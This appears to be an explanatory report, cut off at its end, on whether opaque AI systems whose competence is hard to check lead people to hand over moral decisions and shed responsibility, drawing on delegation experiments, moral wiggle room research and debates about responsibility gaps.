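# Why opaque AI systems whose competence is hard to check could encourage people to hand over responsibility

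## The claim and the terms it needs

People increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or shape decisions that affect other people. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, lists screening job candidates and recommending whom to hire and fire as current uses. People may hand over such decisions because they think the machine is better at them, because they want to save time, or because they want to feel or look less responsible for the outcome. Economists and psychologists have long studied that last motive in people who delegate to other people. Research on whether it also applies to delegating to machines is more recent, and part of it concerns the fact that users of many AI systems cannot see how they work or easily tell how good they are.

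### Where the claim comes from

In the article *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026), two economists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, suggest that opaque AI systems whose competence is hard to check could encourage people to hand over responsibility. They write about moral decisions, meaning those that distribute benefit or harm among people, such as who gets a scarce treatment or a loan.

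Hüholt and Szech start from older research on delegation between humans. People who must choose on behalf of others sometimes prefer that somebody else choose, especially when every option is bad, and even with no money at stake. Delegating relieves them of responsibility and regret. Citing experiments by Steffel and colleagues, Hüholt and Szech note that the expertise of the delegate (the person or system that receives the decision) then matters less than being able to pass on the responsibility. They add that AI may encourage the same behaviour, since the systems are "often opaque and their competence is hard to verify".

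A hypothetical manager must lay off three of the twelve people on her team. She can choose them herself or leave the choice to an AI system that her company has bought, which can read the personnel files. The case has the features Hüholt and Szech have in mind: she decides for others, she gains nothing from either her own list or the system's, and each list hurts someone. Freisinger and Schneider used a fictional layoff for a similar purpose in a 2024 study.

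The argument has a gap when applied to her, because if she does not much care how skilled the delegate is, it is unclear why it should matter that she cannot check. On a modest reading, the missing information just doesn't deter her. She would be embarrassed to use a system she knew to be bad, but she has nothing to explain away if she doesn't know how good it is. On a bolder reading, the missing information makes the system more attractive to her, because she is free to believe that it chooses better than she would. That belief lets her see her avoidance as sound management.

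Hüholt and Szech lean towards the bolder reading. They argue that handing a moral choice to another person is hard to justify, because moral judgments are subjective and there are few good reasons to prefer someone else's. An AI looks like a different kind of procedure, and because its abilities are unclear, people can take a generous view of them. They compare this to what economists call moral wiggle room, which is uncertainty that lets people act in their own interest and still think well of themselves.

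Suppose the manager now learns that the system picks about as well as an average manager. On the modest reading, nothing changes, because she never cared much about skill and still has nothing to be embarrassed about. On the bolder reading, she has lost an excuse and should delegate less readily. But Hüholt and Szech also expect that information could increase delegation. A description of how an AI decides may make it look more capable and so weaken algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person. The two expectations are compatible only if one specifies what the information contains. Learning that a system is mediocre and learning that it is excellent both remove uncertainty, but there is no reason to expect people to respond to both in the same way.

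All this is conjecture in the original paper, hedged with "may". Hüholt and Szech's experiments compare an AI delegate with a human one and do not vary how much participants know about the AI.

### Opacity and unverifiable competence

Hüholt and Szech mention opacity and unverifiable competence together. The two often coincide in practice, but they are different properties. A system is opaque to a user who cannot see or follow how it reaches its output. Its competence is unverifiable for a user who cannot find out how good it is at the task without more effort or expense than they would accept. A user can have either kind of knowledge without the other, which gives four combinations.

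| | The user can find out how good it is | The user cannot find out at a bearable cost |
|---|---|---|
| **The user can follow it** | A points rule on one sheet of paper, with ten years of recorded results | The same rule on its first day of use |
| **The user cannot follow it** | A proof from an AI model, with a version that a computer can check line by line | A proof from the same kind of model, with no such version |

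Mathematics supplies unusually clear examples for the bottom row. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had produced solutions to ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Someone who doesn't know how Astra found a proof, and couldn't follow it by reading it, can still run the check.

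OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October 2026 included both cases. The company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and most of the work came from a model it had not released. Even specialists cannot understand some of the texts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results come with a complete Lean proof, and for those the unreadable prose matters less. For the others, a reader needs an expert who has time to check the work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a February note on earlier attempts, described correctness as "hard to establish without expert review".

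The need for checking soon became clear. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of manuscripts with Lean proofs at about 42 per cent. It also reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

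These manuscripts show why the definition of unverifiable competence includes cost. Anyone with enough training and patience could in principle check a proof that has no Lean version, but most readers will not spend weeks on it or pay someone who would, so they will not know how good it is. The same proof may therefore be verifiable only for a specialist. Cost also distinguishes a system that a user cannot check from one that she has decided not to check. If the manager could open an independent audit of the layoff system with one click but doesn't, the system is still verifiable. She may be engaging in wilful ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would make a preferred choice harder to justify. Her motive might well be the one that Hüholt and Szech describe, but the system's design would not be what kept her from knowing.

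When Lean checks a proof, it confirms that the proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the October release that nobody had yet done so for these results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a related mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to the article, a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

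To judge the model's competence, a reader needs its record across many problems, including its failures, rather than a check of one proof. OpenAI had given its model roughly 4,000 problems to obtain results on 372, so a reader who knows that one proof is sound knows little about the next attempt.

The top row of the table needs no advanced technology. Suppose the company replaces the AI with a written rule that gives each employee one point for each year of service and two for each good appraisal, and the three with the lowest totals lose their jobs. The manager can follow every step and do the sums by hand. But if nobody has compared the rule's choices with anything, she still does not know whether it chooses well. She could learn something from ten years of records on how teams fared afterwards, though she and the company would have to agree on what "well" means.

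That last difficulty arises whether a person or an AI system decides whom to lay off. No proof assistant can check who should lose a job. The company never learns how the three would have done had they stayed, and reasonable people disagree on whether seniority, performance or need should count. Hüholt and Szech argue that in moral dilemmas generally, the idea of expertise applies less well where there is no clear right answer. A human colleague's competence at choosing the three is therefore also hard to verify, and his reasoning is hard to see. Hüholt and Szech describe the human delegate in their experiments as "equally non-transparent". So opacity and hard-to-verify competence can explain the appeal of AI in particular only if AI systems are more opaque and harder to verify than people, or if users respond differently to the same ignorance when it concerns a machine.

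### Delegation and reliance

The manager delegates when she lets the system make the decision. She relies on the system when she follows its advice but still decides herself. In the layoff case, she delegates by pressing a button that puts the system's choice into effect. With reliance, the system shows her three names and its recommendation, and she signs the letters or changes the list.

The difference between reliance and delegation matters for responsibility. Someone who relies on a system's advice about dismissals can object before she signs, and her signature records that she did not. She may follow the advice every time and still regard each dismissal as her own act. Delegation removes that chance to object, and it can also spare her from learning the outcome. A study of how readily people take advice therefore does not show how readily they would give up the decision, particularly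 if the study's questions have right answers and the participants are trying to find them.

In practice, the line between relying on a system and delegating to it is blurry. A manager who signs every list unread is formally relying on the system, but she has come close to delegating. This matters for rules that require a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what a system proposes and can overrule it. Hüholt and Szech doubt that the safeguard works well when the reviewer would rather not look closely.

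Responsibility shedding means delegating or relying in order to feel, or be held, less responsible for the outcome. It is narrower than delegation or reliance, neither of which implies a motive. The manager might press the button because she thinks the system is fairer than she is, because she is busy, or because she cannot face choosing, and someone who sees only that she pressed it cannot tell which reason applies.

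### Four outcomes

People who say that AI encourages handing over responsibility may mean any of four things, which researchers measure differently.

*How often people delegate* is, in the example, the share of managers who press the button. Hüholt and Szech's suggestion is most directly about this rate. A test of the suggestion would compare the rates under systems that differ in opacity or in how easily users can check them.

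A manager who hands over the choice to a system may still have to give it a goal. She might ask it to keep the team's skills in balance, or to save as much salary as possible, knowing that this will fall on the longest-serving staff. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development treats how people instruct a machine as a separate matter. Opacity could change what people ask for even if it doesn't change how many of them delegate, for instance if a vague goal lets a manager avoid spelling out something she would not do herself.

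*Felt responsibility* is how responsible a person says they feel for an outcome. Hüholt and Szech measure a broader notion by asking people how far they agree, on a five-point scale, that they would like to be fully responsible for the decision, that they feel responsible for its outcome, and that they have a moral obligation to make the decision. A person's answers can differ. For example, a manager may want none of the responsibility for a decision but still feel very responsible for its outcome.

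*Attributed responsibility* is how much blame, credit or punishment other people give a person for an outcome. For the manager, those people include the three staff who lost their jobs, the nine who kept theirs, her superiors and perhaps an employment tribunal. Philosophers also discuss responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and no person seems fairly responsible for it. Calling a case a responsibility gap is a judgment about who deserves blame, not who receives it, so the staff may blame the manager fiercely even where a philosopher sees a gap.

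Evidence on one of these outcomes does not settle the others. The manager can delegate the decision and still lie awake over it. She can also feel relieved while her staff resent her more for leaving their jobs to a machine. If people who delegate report feeling less responsible than people who decide for themselves, delegating may have reduced their sense of responsibility, or people who felt little responsibility to begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

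Blame can affect delegation through what people expect. A manager who expects her staff to blame her less if a machine makes a decision has a reason to let it decide, even if she is wrong about them. Experiments on blame measure how observers react. To find out whether those reactions affect the manager's choice, a researcher would also have to ask her what reactions she expected.

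## The theoretical arguments for and against

An opaque system could make it easier for the manager to hand over responsibility in at least three ways. It may blur the link between what she does and what happens to her staff. It may let her overrate its skill. It may also leave her without the knowledge and control that people usually require before they hold someone responsible. These depend on different kinds of ignorance, so telling users more about a system could remove one kind without removing the others.

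### Moral wiggle room

The phrase "moral wiggle room" comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006), which tested whether people who share money in experiments care about the other person or only dislike looking unfair. The experiment used a version of the dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) decides how much both they and the other player (the receiver) get. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the receiver $1, while option B paid each of them $5. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74 per cent of dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that a stranger would get $4 more.

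Another group of dictators did not know at first how much each option would give the receiver. A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid $5, but the receiver's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that A gave the receiver $5 and B gave $1. Dictators could click a button to find out which applied, for free. Of these dictators, 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those chose A. When A did hurt the receiver, only 37 per cent of dictators chose the fair option, half the share in the plain game.

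Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. In the plain game, a dictator can't take the extra dollar and still think well of herself. When the consequences are unclear, she can take A and tell herself that it may well have been best for everyone. She doesn't have to believe that she did no harm, because not knowing whether she did is enough.

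Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment that borrows the original's title, suspected that some dictators had not bothered to click or had not wanted to wait. They had each dictator open one of two folders, one with the missing information and one without, so that both choices took the same effort. Just over half still chose ignorance, and the share of fair choices fell from 78 per cent in the plain game to 22 per cent. Only 27 of their 54 students were dictators, so these percentages come from very few people. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, gives a more reliable and smaller estimate. About 40 per cent of participants avoid easily available information about how their actions affect others, and altruistic choices are 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants receive the information.

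The manager's case partly resembles the game. With the points rule on paper, she can work out which three people will be dismissed before she presses the button, so pressing it amounts to choosing them. With an opaque system, she can't foresee the names. She has only used the system, and she can't follow the steps from there to a particular dismissal. Hüholt and Szech, citing Fahrenwaldt and colleagues, add that wiggle room also makes it hard to tell whether someone's intentions were self-serving. The manager may have wanted a fairer list or to avoid an unpleasant task, and pressing the button is consistent with both motives.

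The comparison is imperfect, because the dictators gained a dollar and the manager gains only relief. More importantly, the dictators chose not to look, while someone who uses an opaque system may have no way to look. That could make the manager's position more comfortable, since she never has to turn down information. But the dictators also found an excuse in a game whose rules they understood completely, so people don't need an opaque machine to find one.

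Another version of the experiment, which Dana and colleagues called plausible deniability, supports the same point. If a dictator took too long to choose, a computer cut in and picked A or B with equal probability. Several dictators let this happen although they seem to have had enough time, and those who did choose were more often selfish than dictators in the plain game. Everyone knew that the computer was in effect tossing a coin, so it was neither opaque nor of uncertain quality, but the receiver couldn't tell whether the dictator or the computer had made the choice. An AI system creates the same kind of uncertainty whenever the staff can't tell whether the manager or the software drew up the list, and publishing the software's inner workings would not remove it.

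Spiekermann and Weiss suggest a more charitable reading, in which some dictators think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Such people follow a rule that requires less of them when they are uncertain, so they are not deceiving themselves. The manager might likewise sincerely believe that she must agonise over the list only if she can tell a better list from a worse one.

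### Flattering beliefs about the system

Wiggle room lets the manager leave a question open, whereas a motivated belief, one she holds partly because it is convenient, answers it in her favour. On the bolder reading of Hüholt and Szech's suggestion, because nobody can show otherwise, she comes to believe that the system chooses better than she does. Hüholt and Szech write that delegators turn the AI into a kind of "magic wizard", crediting it with better decisions without being able to say what makes it better.

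People can do something similar with principles of fairness. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow in which every participant stuffed ten envelopes. The experimenter credited dictators with more money per envelope than receivers, and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. The dictators then divided each pair's joint credit and kept 59 per cent of it on average. Konow then asked them, without warning, to divide money between two strangers whose rates differed in the same way. They had nothing to gain this time, but on average they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally. Some of the dictators had apparently come to believe in the principle that suited them. If the same happens with beliefs about AI, a manager who talks herself into trusting the system so that she can escape one decision may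 keep recommending it to colleagues, even for decisions in which she has no stake.

Spiekermann also describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which the convenient belief was about a procedure. One player, the proposer, suggested how to divide $10, and the other, the responder, could accept or leave both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, offer $8 for herself and $2 for the responder, or let a coin toss decide between those two splits. Of the proposers, 81 per cent considered the coin toss fair, compared with 51 per cent of responders, though proposers guessed that 76 per cent of responders would. A coin toss is about as transparent as a procedure can be, so people can evidently think too well of a procedure they fully understand, at least when judging whether it is fair to use. When nobody knows how good an AI system is, people are just as free to think too well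 of it on a factual question, such as how often it chooses well.

Paying people for accuracy seems to restrain such beliefs. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* reports on research by Shalvi and others in which people interpreted ambiguous information in their own favour. The effect did not emerge when the researchers paid participants for accuracy, which suggests they had not just been confused. By the same logic, a manager whose bonus depended on how the remaining nine people performed would find it harder to keep overrating the system.

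This mechanism depends much more on whether users can check the system's competence than on how opaque the system is. A points rule on its first day of use leaves far more room for flattery than an opaque AI with a long public record.

### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she knew enough about what she was doing and had enough control over it. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, add that ignorance or a lack of control excuses her only if it is not her own fault.

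Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that there may be nobody who meets these conditions when a machine can learn. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how the machine will behave. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is to blame if the machine does something else. This arrangement fails when a machine changes its own behaviour in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator did not tell it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had altered its own settings since delivery. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

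Part of Matthias's argument concerns opacity. Older expert systems stored their knowledge as written rules, which a person could inspect and correct. A neural network spreads what it has learned over the strengths of many connections. An engineer can give it test cases and observe its outputs, but Matthias writes that the engineer cannot look at the information stored inside or see what is missing. His worry about machines that change in use would not apply to a layoff system that stopped learning after its release, but his worry about opacity would.

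The lift case also shows how this argument differs from the one about flattering beliefs. Matthias allows that someone might prove mathematically that the lifts will eventually reach the lowest possible average waiting time. Everyone would then know the system is good, but nobody could predict or control what it does to a particular executive on a particular afternoon. Likewise, after ten years of excellent results, the manager would know that the layoff system chooses well on the whole, but not why it picked the colleague in her office.

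In another of his examples, a system diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in clinics that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Requiring an expert to confirm every result would solve the problem of responsibility, but these clinics use the system because they have no expert, so they also have no practical way to check its diagnoses.

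Latsis (2020), writing with a co-author in *The Conversation*, makes two claims that do not follow from such a gap alone. The first is that when AI displaces human judgment, people's sense of responsibility blurs or disappears. The second is that companies and public bodies may adopt AI "precisely in order to insulate themselves from blame". They compare this to bureaucracies, in which ordinary people did terrible things without guilt because they had shifted the blame to impersonal rules and to their leaders. They add that with AI, the leaders can shift the blame as well.

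This argument relies on an analogy with bureaucracy and has no measurements to support it. The analogy also gives a reason to doubt how much opacity matters, because bureaucratic rules are often perfectly clear. If they still relieve officials of guilt, much of that relief may come from no person having made the decision, and a clear AI system could provide it as well as an opaque one.

### A worked example

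Motivated belief is the easiest of the three mechanisms to illustrate with numbers, and the ones used here are invented for this report. Suppose that the manager picks a good list with probability 0.7. A good list is worth 10 and a bad one is worth nothing, so deciding herself is worth 7 on average. Handing over the responsibility is worth another 1 to her, but only if she can believe that the AI is at least as good as she is. Otherwise she would feel no relief, because she would know that she had given her staff a worse decision to spare herself.

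| What she knows about the AI | What she believes | Delegating, in her eyes | Deciding herself | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check puts it at 0.65 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 7 | Decides herself |
| A check puts it at 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 + 1 = 8.5 | 7 | Delegates |
| It lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and she wants to delegate | 0.72 | 7.2 + 1 = 8.2 | 7 | Delegates |
| It lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and she is cautious | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | Decides herself |

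If a check shows that the AI's competence is 0.65, delegating lowers the quality of the decision by 0.5 on average and brings her no relief, so she keeps the decision. If she knows only that its competence is between 0.5 and 0.8, she can settle on 0.72, and she then delegates, even though the system may be the same one. If its true competence is 0.65, the 0.5 loss in quality falls mostly on her team, while she gains 1 in relief. If it is 0.5, the decision is worse by 2 on average and she gains the same relief.

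Her belief has to fit what she knows. If the range ended at 0.68, she could not believe that the AI was as good as she is. She could still get her excuse by lowering her opinion of her own judgment, perhaps by deciding that she can't be objective about people she has lunch with every day.

The condition on her relief matters a lot. If she felt relieved regardless of the system's quality, hiding that quality would make little difference, except for really poor systems. She would delegate even at a known 0.65, because 6.5 plus 1 is more than 7, and a check would stop her only if it put the system below 0.6. This case is close to the modest reading of Hüholt and Szech's suggestion, on which she never cared much about skill.

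The cautious manager in the last row also can't check the system, but she assumes the worst and so expects delegating to lose 2. Opacity therefore keeps her from using a system that she would have adopted if a check had put it at 0.75. Whether opacity raises or lowers delegation overall depends on how many managers are of each kind. If every figure between 0.5 and 0.8 is equally likely, a check would put the system at 0.7 or higher one time in three, and both kinds of manager would then delegate. Without a check, all the self-flattering managers delegate and none of the cautious ones do. On these numbers, opacity increases delegation if more than a third of managers are self-flattering, and reduces it if fewer are.

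The same assumptions show when she would refuse a free check. An outsider would put the unchecked system at 0.65 on average, so delegating to it is worth 6.5 plus 1 for her relief, or 7.5. If she has it checked, then one time in three she delegates to a system that averages 0.75, which is worth 8.5 with the relief, and otherwise she decides herself for 7. This also averages 7.5, so the check is worth nothing to her. If her relief were worth 2 instead of 1, staying ignorant would be worth 8.5 and checking only about 7.8, so she would refuse the check, much as the dictators chose not to press the button.

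### Reasons to expect less delegation

Opaque AI systems may well make people cautious more often than they encourage people to hand over responsibility. Much of the research on algorithm aversion finds people reluctant to leave moral decisions to machines. A manager who knows nothing about a system may also remember stories of biased hiring software more readily than stories of software that worked. If she fears a scandal more than she values relief from responsibility, not knowing how good the system is gives her a reason to avoid it.

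The manager may also have to account for the decision. According to Matthias, calling someone responsible partly means that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. An employee who has lost his job will ask why he was on the list. A manager who chose him herself or used the points rule can give a reason. A manager who used an opaque system can only say that the system picked him, which is likely to sound worse to him, and perhaps to a tribunal, than a reason he disagrees with. Using an opaque system could therefore expose her to blame from others, even though it makes her feel less responsible.

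How much this deters her depends on what her audience will accept as an answer. She will struggle if they want a reason for each name, but if a reason for using the system is enough, she can point out that the company bought it and that every other department uses it. Lang and colleagues describe a medical version of this defence. Where the profession has tested a system properly and accepts it as the standard of care, a doctor who defers to it arguably does no wrong, even if a patient comes to harm. A new layoff system has no such standing, but it could gain some merely by becoming common.

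A further objection is that using an unchecked system may itself be negligent. Spiekermann defends "obligations of inquiry", duties to find out morally important facts when one has a reasonable opportunity. A manager who ignores an audit that she could open with one click violates such a duty. Under the proviso in Lang and colleagues' account, her ignorance does not excuse her because it is her own fault.

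How much blame the manager deserves for the result is disputed. Goodrich, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, discusses people who do wrong unwittingly because they earlier failed to inform themselves. Conservatives, in Goodrich's terms, hold such people fully culpable for the later wrong, and moderates hold them culpable to some degree. Goodrich prefers the moderate view but concedes that its liberal critics have posed a hard question about why blame for failing to find out should carry over to what the person then does in ignorance. On the conservative view, leaving the audit unopened does not reduce the manager's blame, while on the moderate view it may reduce it a little.

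The objection changes when nobody can reasonably check the system. The manager then has no duty to find out whether it is competent, because she has no reasonable opportunity to do so. But she can still decline to use it, and her critics will say that she should have, given what was at stake for twelve people. She may be to blame for relying on a system she knew nothing about, even though she is not to blame for her ignorance.

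This argument concerns how much blame the manager deserves, but people do not always feel or act accordingly. Many dictators in the experiment had a very clear duty to inquire and still did not click. A charge of negligence will affect how often managers delegate only if they expect someone to make it.

### When handing over the decision may be right

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that in medicine a reliable record can justify trust in a system even if nobody can see how it works, so someone who trusts an opaque system need not be careless or self-deceived. Lang and colleagues report a related argument by London, who notes that doctors already rely on drugs whose causal mechanisms are not well understood, and on overall impressions of patients that they could not fully put into words. If medicine accepts these because of their results, he argues,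 it has no special reason to reject an opaque algorithm with results as good.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks opacity itself is the problem. It is weaker for systems whose competence can't be checked, because it relies on a track record that they lack. A hospital can compare a cancer system's diagnoses with later biopsies, but the manager's company has no comparable test for its layoffs. The argument therefore supports delegation mainly where users have the least room to overrate the system.

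Even when an AI has a good record, relying on it leaves some questions about responsibility open. Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who thinks a tumour is malignant. An AI with a better record than his classifies it as benign, and he defers to it because he was wrong in earlier disagreements. The tumour turns out to be malignant, and the patient dies. The radiologist trusted the AI honestly and with good reason, and he wasn't trying to avoid responsibility. Yet he gave up a correct diagnosis, and it isn't obvious whom the patient's family should blame.

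Whether such cases leave a real gap is controversial. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts respondents to Matthias into those who doubt the gap exists, those who accept it but see little need for concern, and those who find it worrying. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts the gap exists and describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, also argues that autonomous AI causes no such gap.

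A common argument against the gap is that whoever chose to delegate is responsible for the outcome. Lang and colleagues attribute this view to Di Nucci and illustrate it with a hospital that uses a machine to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources. The clinicians are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board with the same weights. The example is persuasive partly because the clinicians know the weights. The manager doesn't know what her system gives weight to, and Matthias would reply that responsibility requires this knowledge. One objection to that reply is that she knew she lacked this knowledge when she pressed the button.

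If Tigard or Di Nucci is right, the manager is wrong to think that she is no longer responsible for the outcome. But that belief can still lead her to delegate. Denying that there is a responsibility gap therefore doesn't refute the prediction that people will use opaque systems to feel less responsible, though it does give stronger grounds for criticising people who do so. Lang and colleagues accept that there are gaps and propose a remedy that bears more directly on behaviour. They want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and companies to voluntarily take on a share of responsibility, even for harms that are not strictly their fault. If the manager's company had a similar rule and she took it seriously, the relief worth 1 in the worked example would shrink or vanish, whatever she believed about the AI. She would then delegate only if she expected a better list.

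Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, disputes the idea that the relief is suspect. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something that matters morally, and whoever decides has to live with that. Danaher argues that handing such choices to machines can be good, and that people should sometimes welcome the resulting responsibility gap instead of trying to close it. The layoff fits his description fairly well. Every possible list hurts someone, and the manager's weeks of lost sleep do not help the three people on hers. If the AI chose as well as she does, delegating would relieve her without making her team worse off.

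It is hard to know whether handing the choice to an opaque system does any harm. If no list of names were better than another, the company could draw lots, and everyone could see that the draw favoured nobody. An opaque system may have a tendency that no one has noticed, such as picking people who took parental leave. The manager would then have escaped a tragic choice by making an avoidable, unjust one. Danaher's argument is strongest when the options really are close and someone has checked the system for that kind of pattern. The manager might still feel some relief after such a check, since she could know that the system is even-handed without having to pick the names herself.

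### Honest trust, saved effort and responsibility shedding

Even if people delegated more to opaque systems than to clear ones, that would not show that they were shedding responsibility. The manager might press the button because she thinks the system is better. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge this possibility, and suggest that the spread of tools like ChatGPT may have led people to trust AI more than an average person with a moral choice. Her belief could be mistaken without being motivated by a wish to avoid the decision. In the worked example, an honest manager who believes 0.72 would believe it just as readily if she had no decision to hand over.

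The manager might also want to save effort. Reading twelve personnel files takes a day, and saving that day could easily matter as much to her as relief from responsibility. Hüholt and Szech argue that effort can't fully explain why people in their experiments delegated more often to an AI than to a person, since both kinds of delegate spared them the same work. That argument doesn't apply when comparing opaque and clear systems. A clear system comes with a rule, an explanation or a record that a conscientious manager will feel she ought to read. An opaque system gives her nothing to read, so it may save her more work without relieving her of any more responsibility.

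The remaining explanation is that the manager wants to shed responsibility, but asking her won't show whether this is right. In Hüholt and Szech's student sample, participants who delegated to the AI most often said that it would make a better decision. Someone who honestly trusted the AI would say this, but so would someone who had talked herself into trusting it. People may be reluctant to admit that they wanted to avoid work or blame, and the reasons can occur together. A tired manager may start out wanting to save time and end up believing that the software is fairer than she is. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to vary how much responsibility the manager keeps while holding the system's quality and the amount of work constant.

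## Experiments in which people can hand a moral choice to an AI

### Delegating to other people

Before anyone ran such experiments with AI, Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham (2016) compared ways to avoid making a choice for someone else, such as leaving it to a colleague, putting it off or flipping a coin. All of these spare a person from weighing the options, but only a colleague can take over the responsibility. People delegated more often when choosing for others than for themselves, but they were not more likely to delay or flip a coin. The researchers concluded that people delegate such choices to avoid feeling responsible or being blamed. Neither the difficulty of the choice nor a lack of concern for the other person explained the pattern.

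Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* reports that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when they were making it for someone else rather than themselves, whether it concerned business, hotels or meals. Steffel and Williams write in the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) that participants delegated more for others even when they were anonymous, so the prospect of feeling responsible was apparently enough to make them delegate.

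The same article describes an experiment in which participants could leave a decision to a coworker, who was sometimes an expert. Overall, they preferred the expert, but when all the options were unappealing, they delegated to anyone who could take responsibility. Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions*, report eight further experiments on consumer choices in which people delegated difficult decisions regardless of the other person's expertise. The researchers distinguish disappointment with a bad outcome from regret at having chosen it. People who expected either were more likely to delegate, but only expected regret had a direct effect.

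These results fit the modest reading of Hüholt and Szech's suggestion, in which the manager cares little about the system's skill. They don't show whether an AI system would serve her purpose. She may see it as more like a colleague, who can take over responsibility, or more like a coin, which can't.

### A choice between two charities

In their first study of delegation to AI, Hüholt and Szech asked 800 people, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, to choose between two real donations. The default was $5 for the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net. The alternative was $7 for Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. GiveWell, a non-profit that evaluates charities, ranks both among the best places to give. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten, and no participant's pay depended on the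 choice.

Before choosing, participants could press a button to delegate. Half could delegate to an AI, and the other half to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both. Those who delegated would never learn which charity received the money. Participants who kept the choice had 20 seconds to make it, and the default applied if they did nothing.

Of the 400 people who could delegate to an AI, 68 (17 per cent) did so, compared with 27 of the 400 who could delegate to a person (6.75 per cent). People were about two and a half times as likely to delegate to the AI, although five in six of those offered it still kept the decision.

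People may have delegated less often to a person than to an AI because they did not want to burden a stranger with the choice. Hüholt and Szech tested this on 592 Americans, some of whom read in red type that the other participant had already decided and would not have to do anything. The notice made almost no difference. Of those who could delegate to a person, 11.6 per cent did so with the notice and 11 per cent without it, compared with 18.6 per cent of those who could delegate to an AI.

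Half of the students had a more unpleasant version of the task, in which they chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy. Slightly fewer of them delegated to the AI than in the other version (16.2 per cent against 17.7), although more should have if people use AI to escape unpleasant choices. Delegation to a human rose from 9 out of 199 to 18 out of 201, which may be chance (p = 0.077). The pattern that Steffel and colleagues had found therefore appeared only weakly for human delegates and not at all for the AI. However, students who called the decision very difficult delegated more often than those who called it very easy (23.7 per cent against 9.8). They rated the difficulty after deciding, so some may have called the decision hard because they had delegated it.

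The students also explained their decisions in their own words, and some gave more than one reason. Hüholt and Szech report that 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent said the person would decide better and 44 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Many more students delegated to the AI, so converting the percentages to numbers of people makes the two groups easier to compare.

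| Reason given | Delegated to a person (27 of 400) | Delegated to the AI (68 of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| It would make a better decision | 1 | 30 |
| The decision was difficult or they had no clear preference | 14 | 22 |
| They had too little information | 5 | 7 |
| They wanted to hand over responsibility | 12 | 13 |

Almost the same number of people in each group of 400 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Forty-one more people delegated to the AI than to the human, and the largest increase was in the number who gave as a reason that it would decide better. This result fits equally well with people honestly trusting the AI and with people believing it would decide better because they wanted to believe it.

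Hüholt and Szech's second, larger study had people choose from a list of reasons instead of answering in their own words. Again, people who delegated to the AI were more likely than those who delegated to a person to say that their delegate would decide better, especially when the donation was real. The two groups cited responsibility about equally often. People cited it more often when nothing real was at stake, although one would expect the opposite if they delegated because a real decision weighed on them. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people may admit to this motive more readily when their decision has no real consequences. They treat all these answers as evidence of how people justify delegating, not of why they do it.

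### Real and hypothetical consequences

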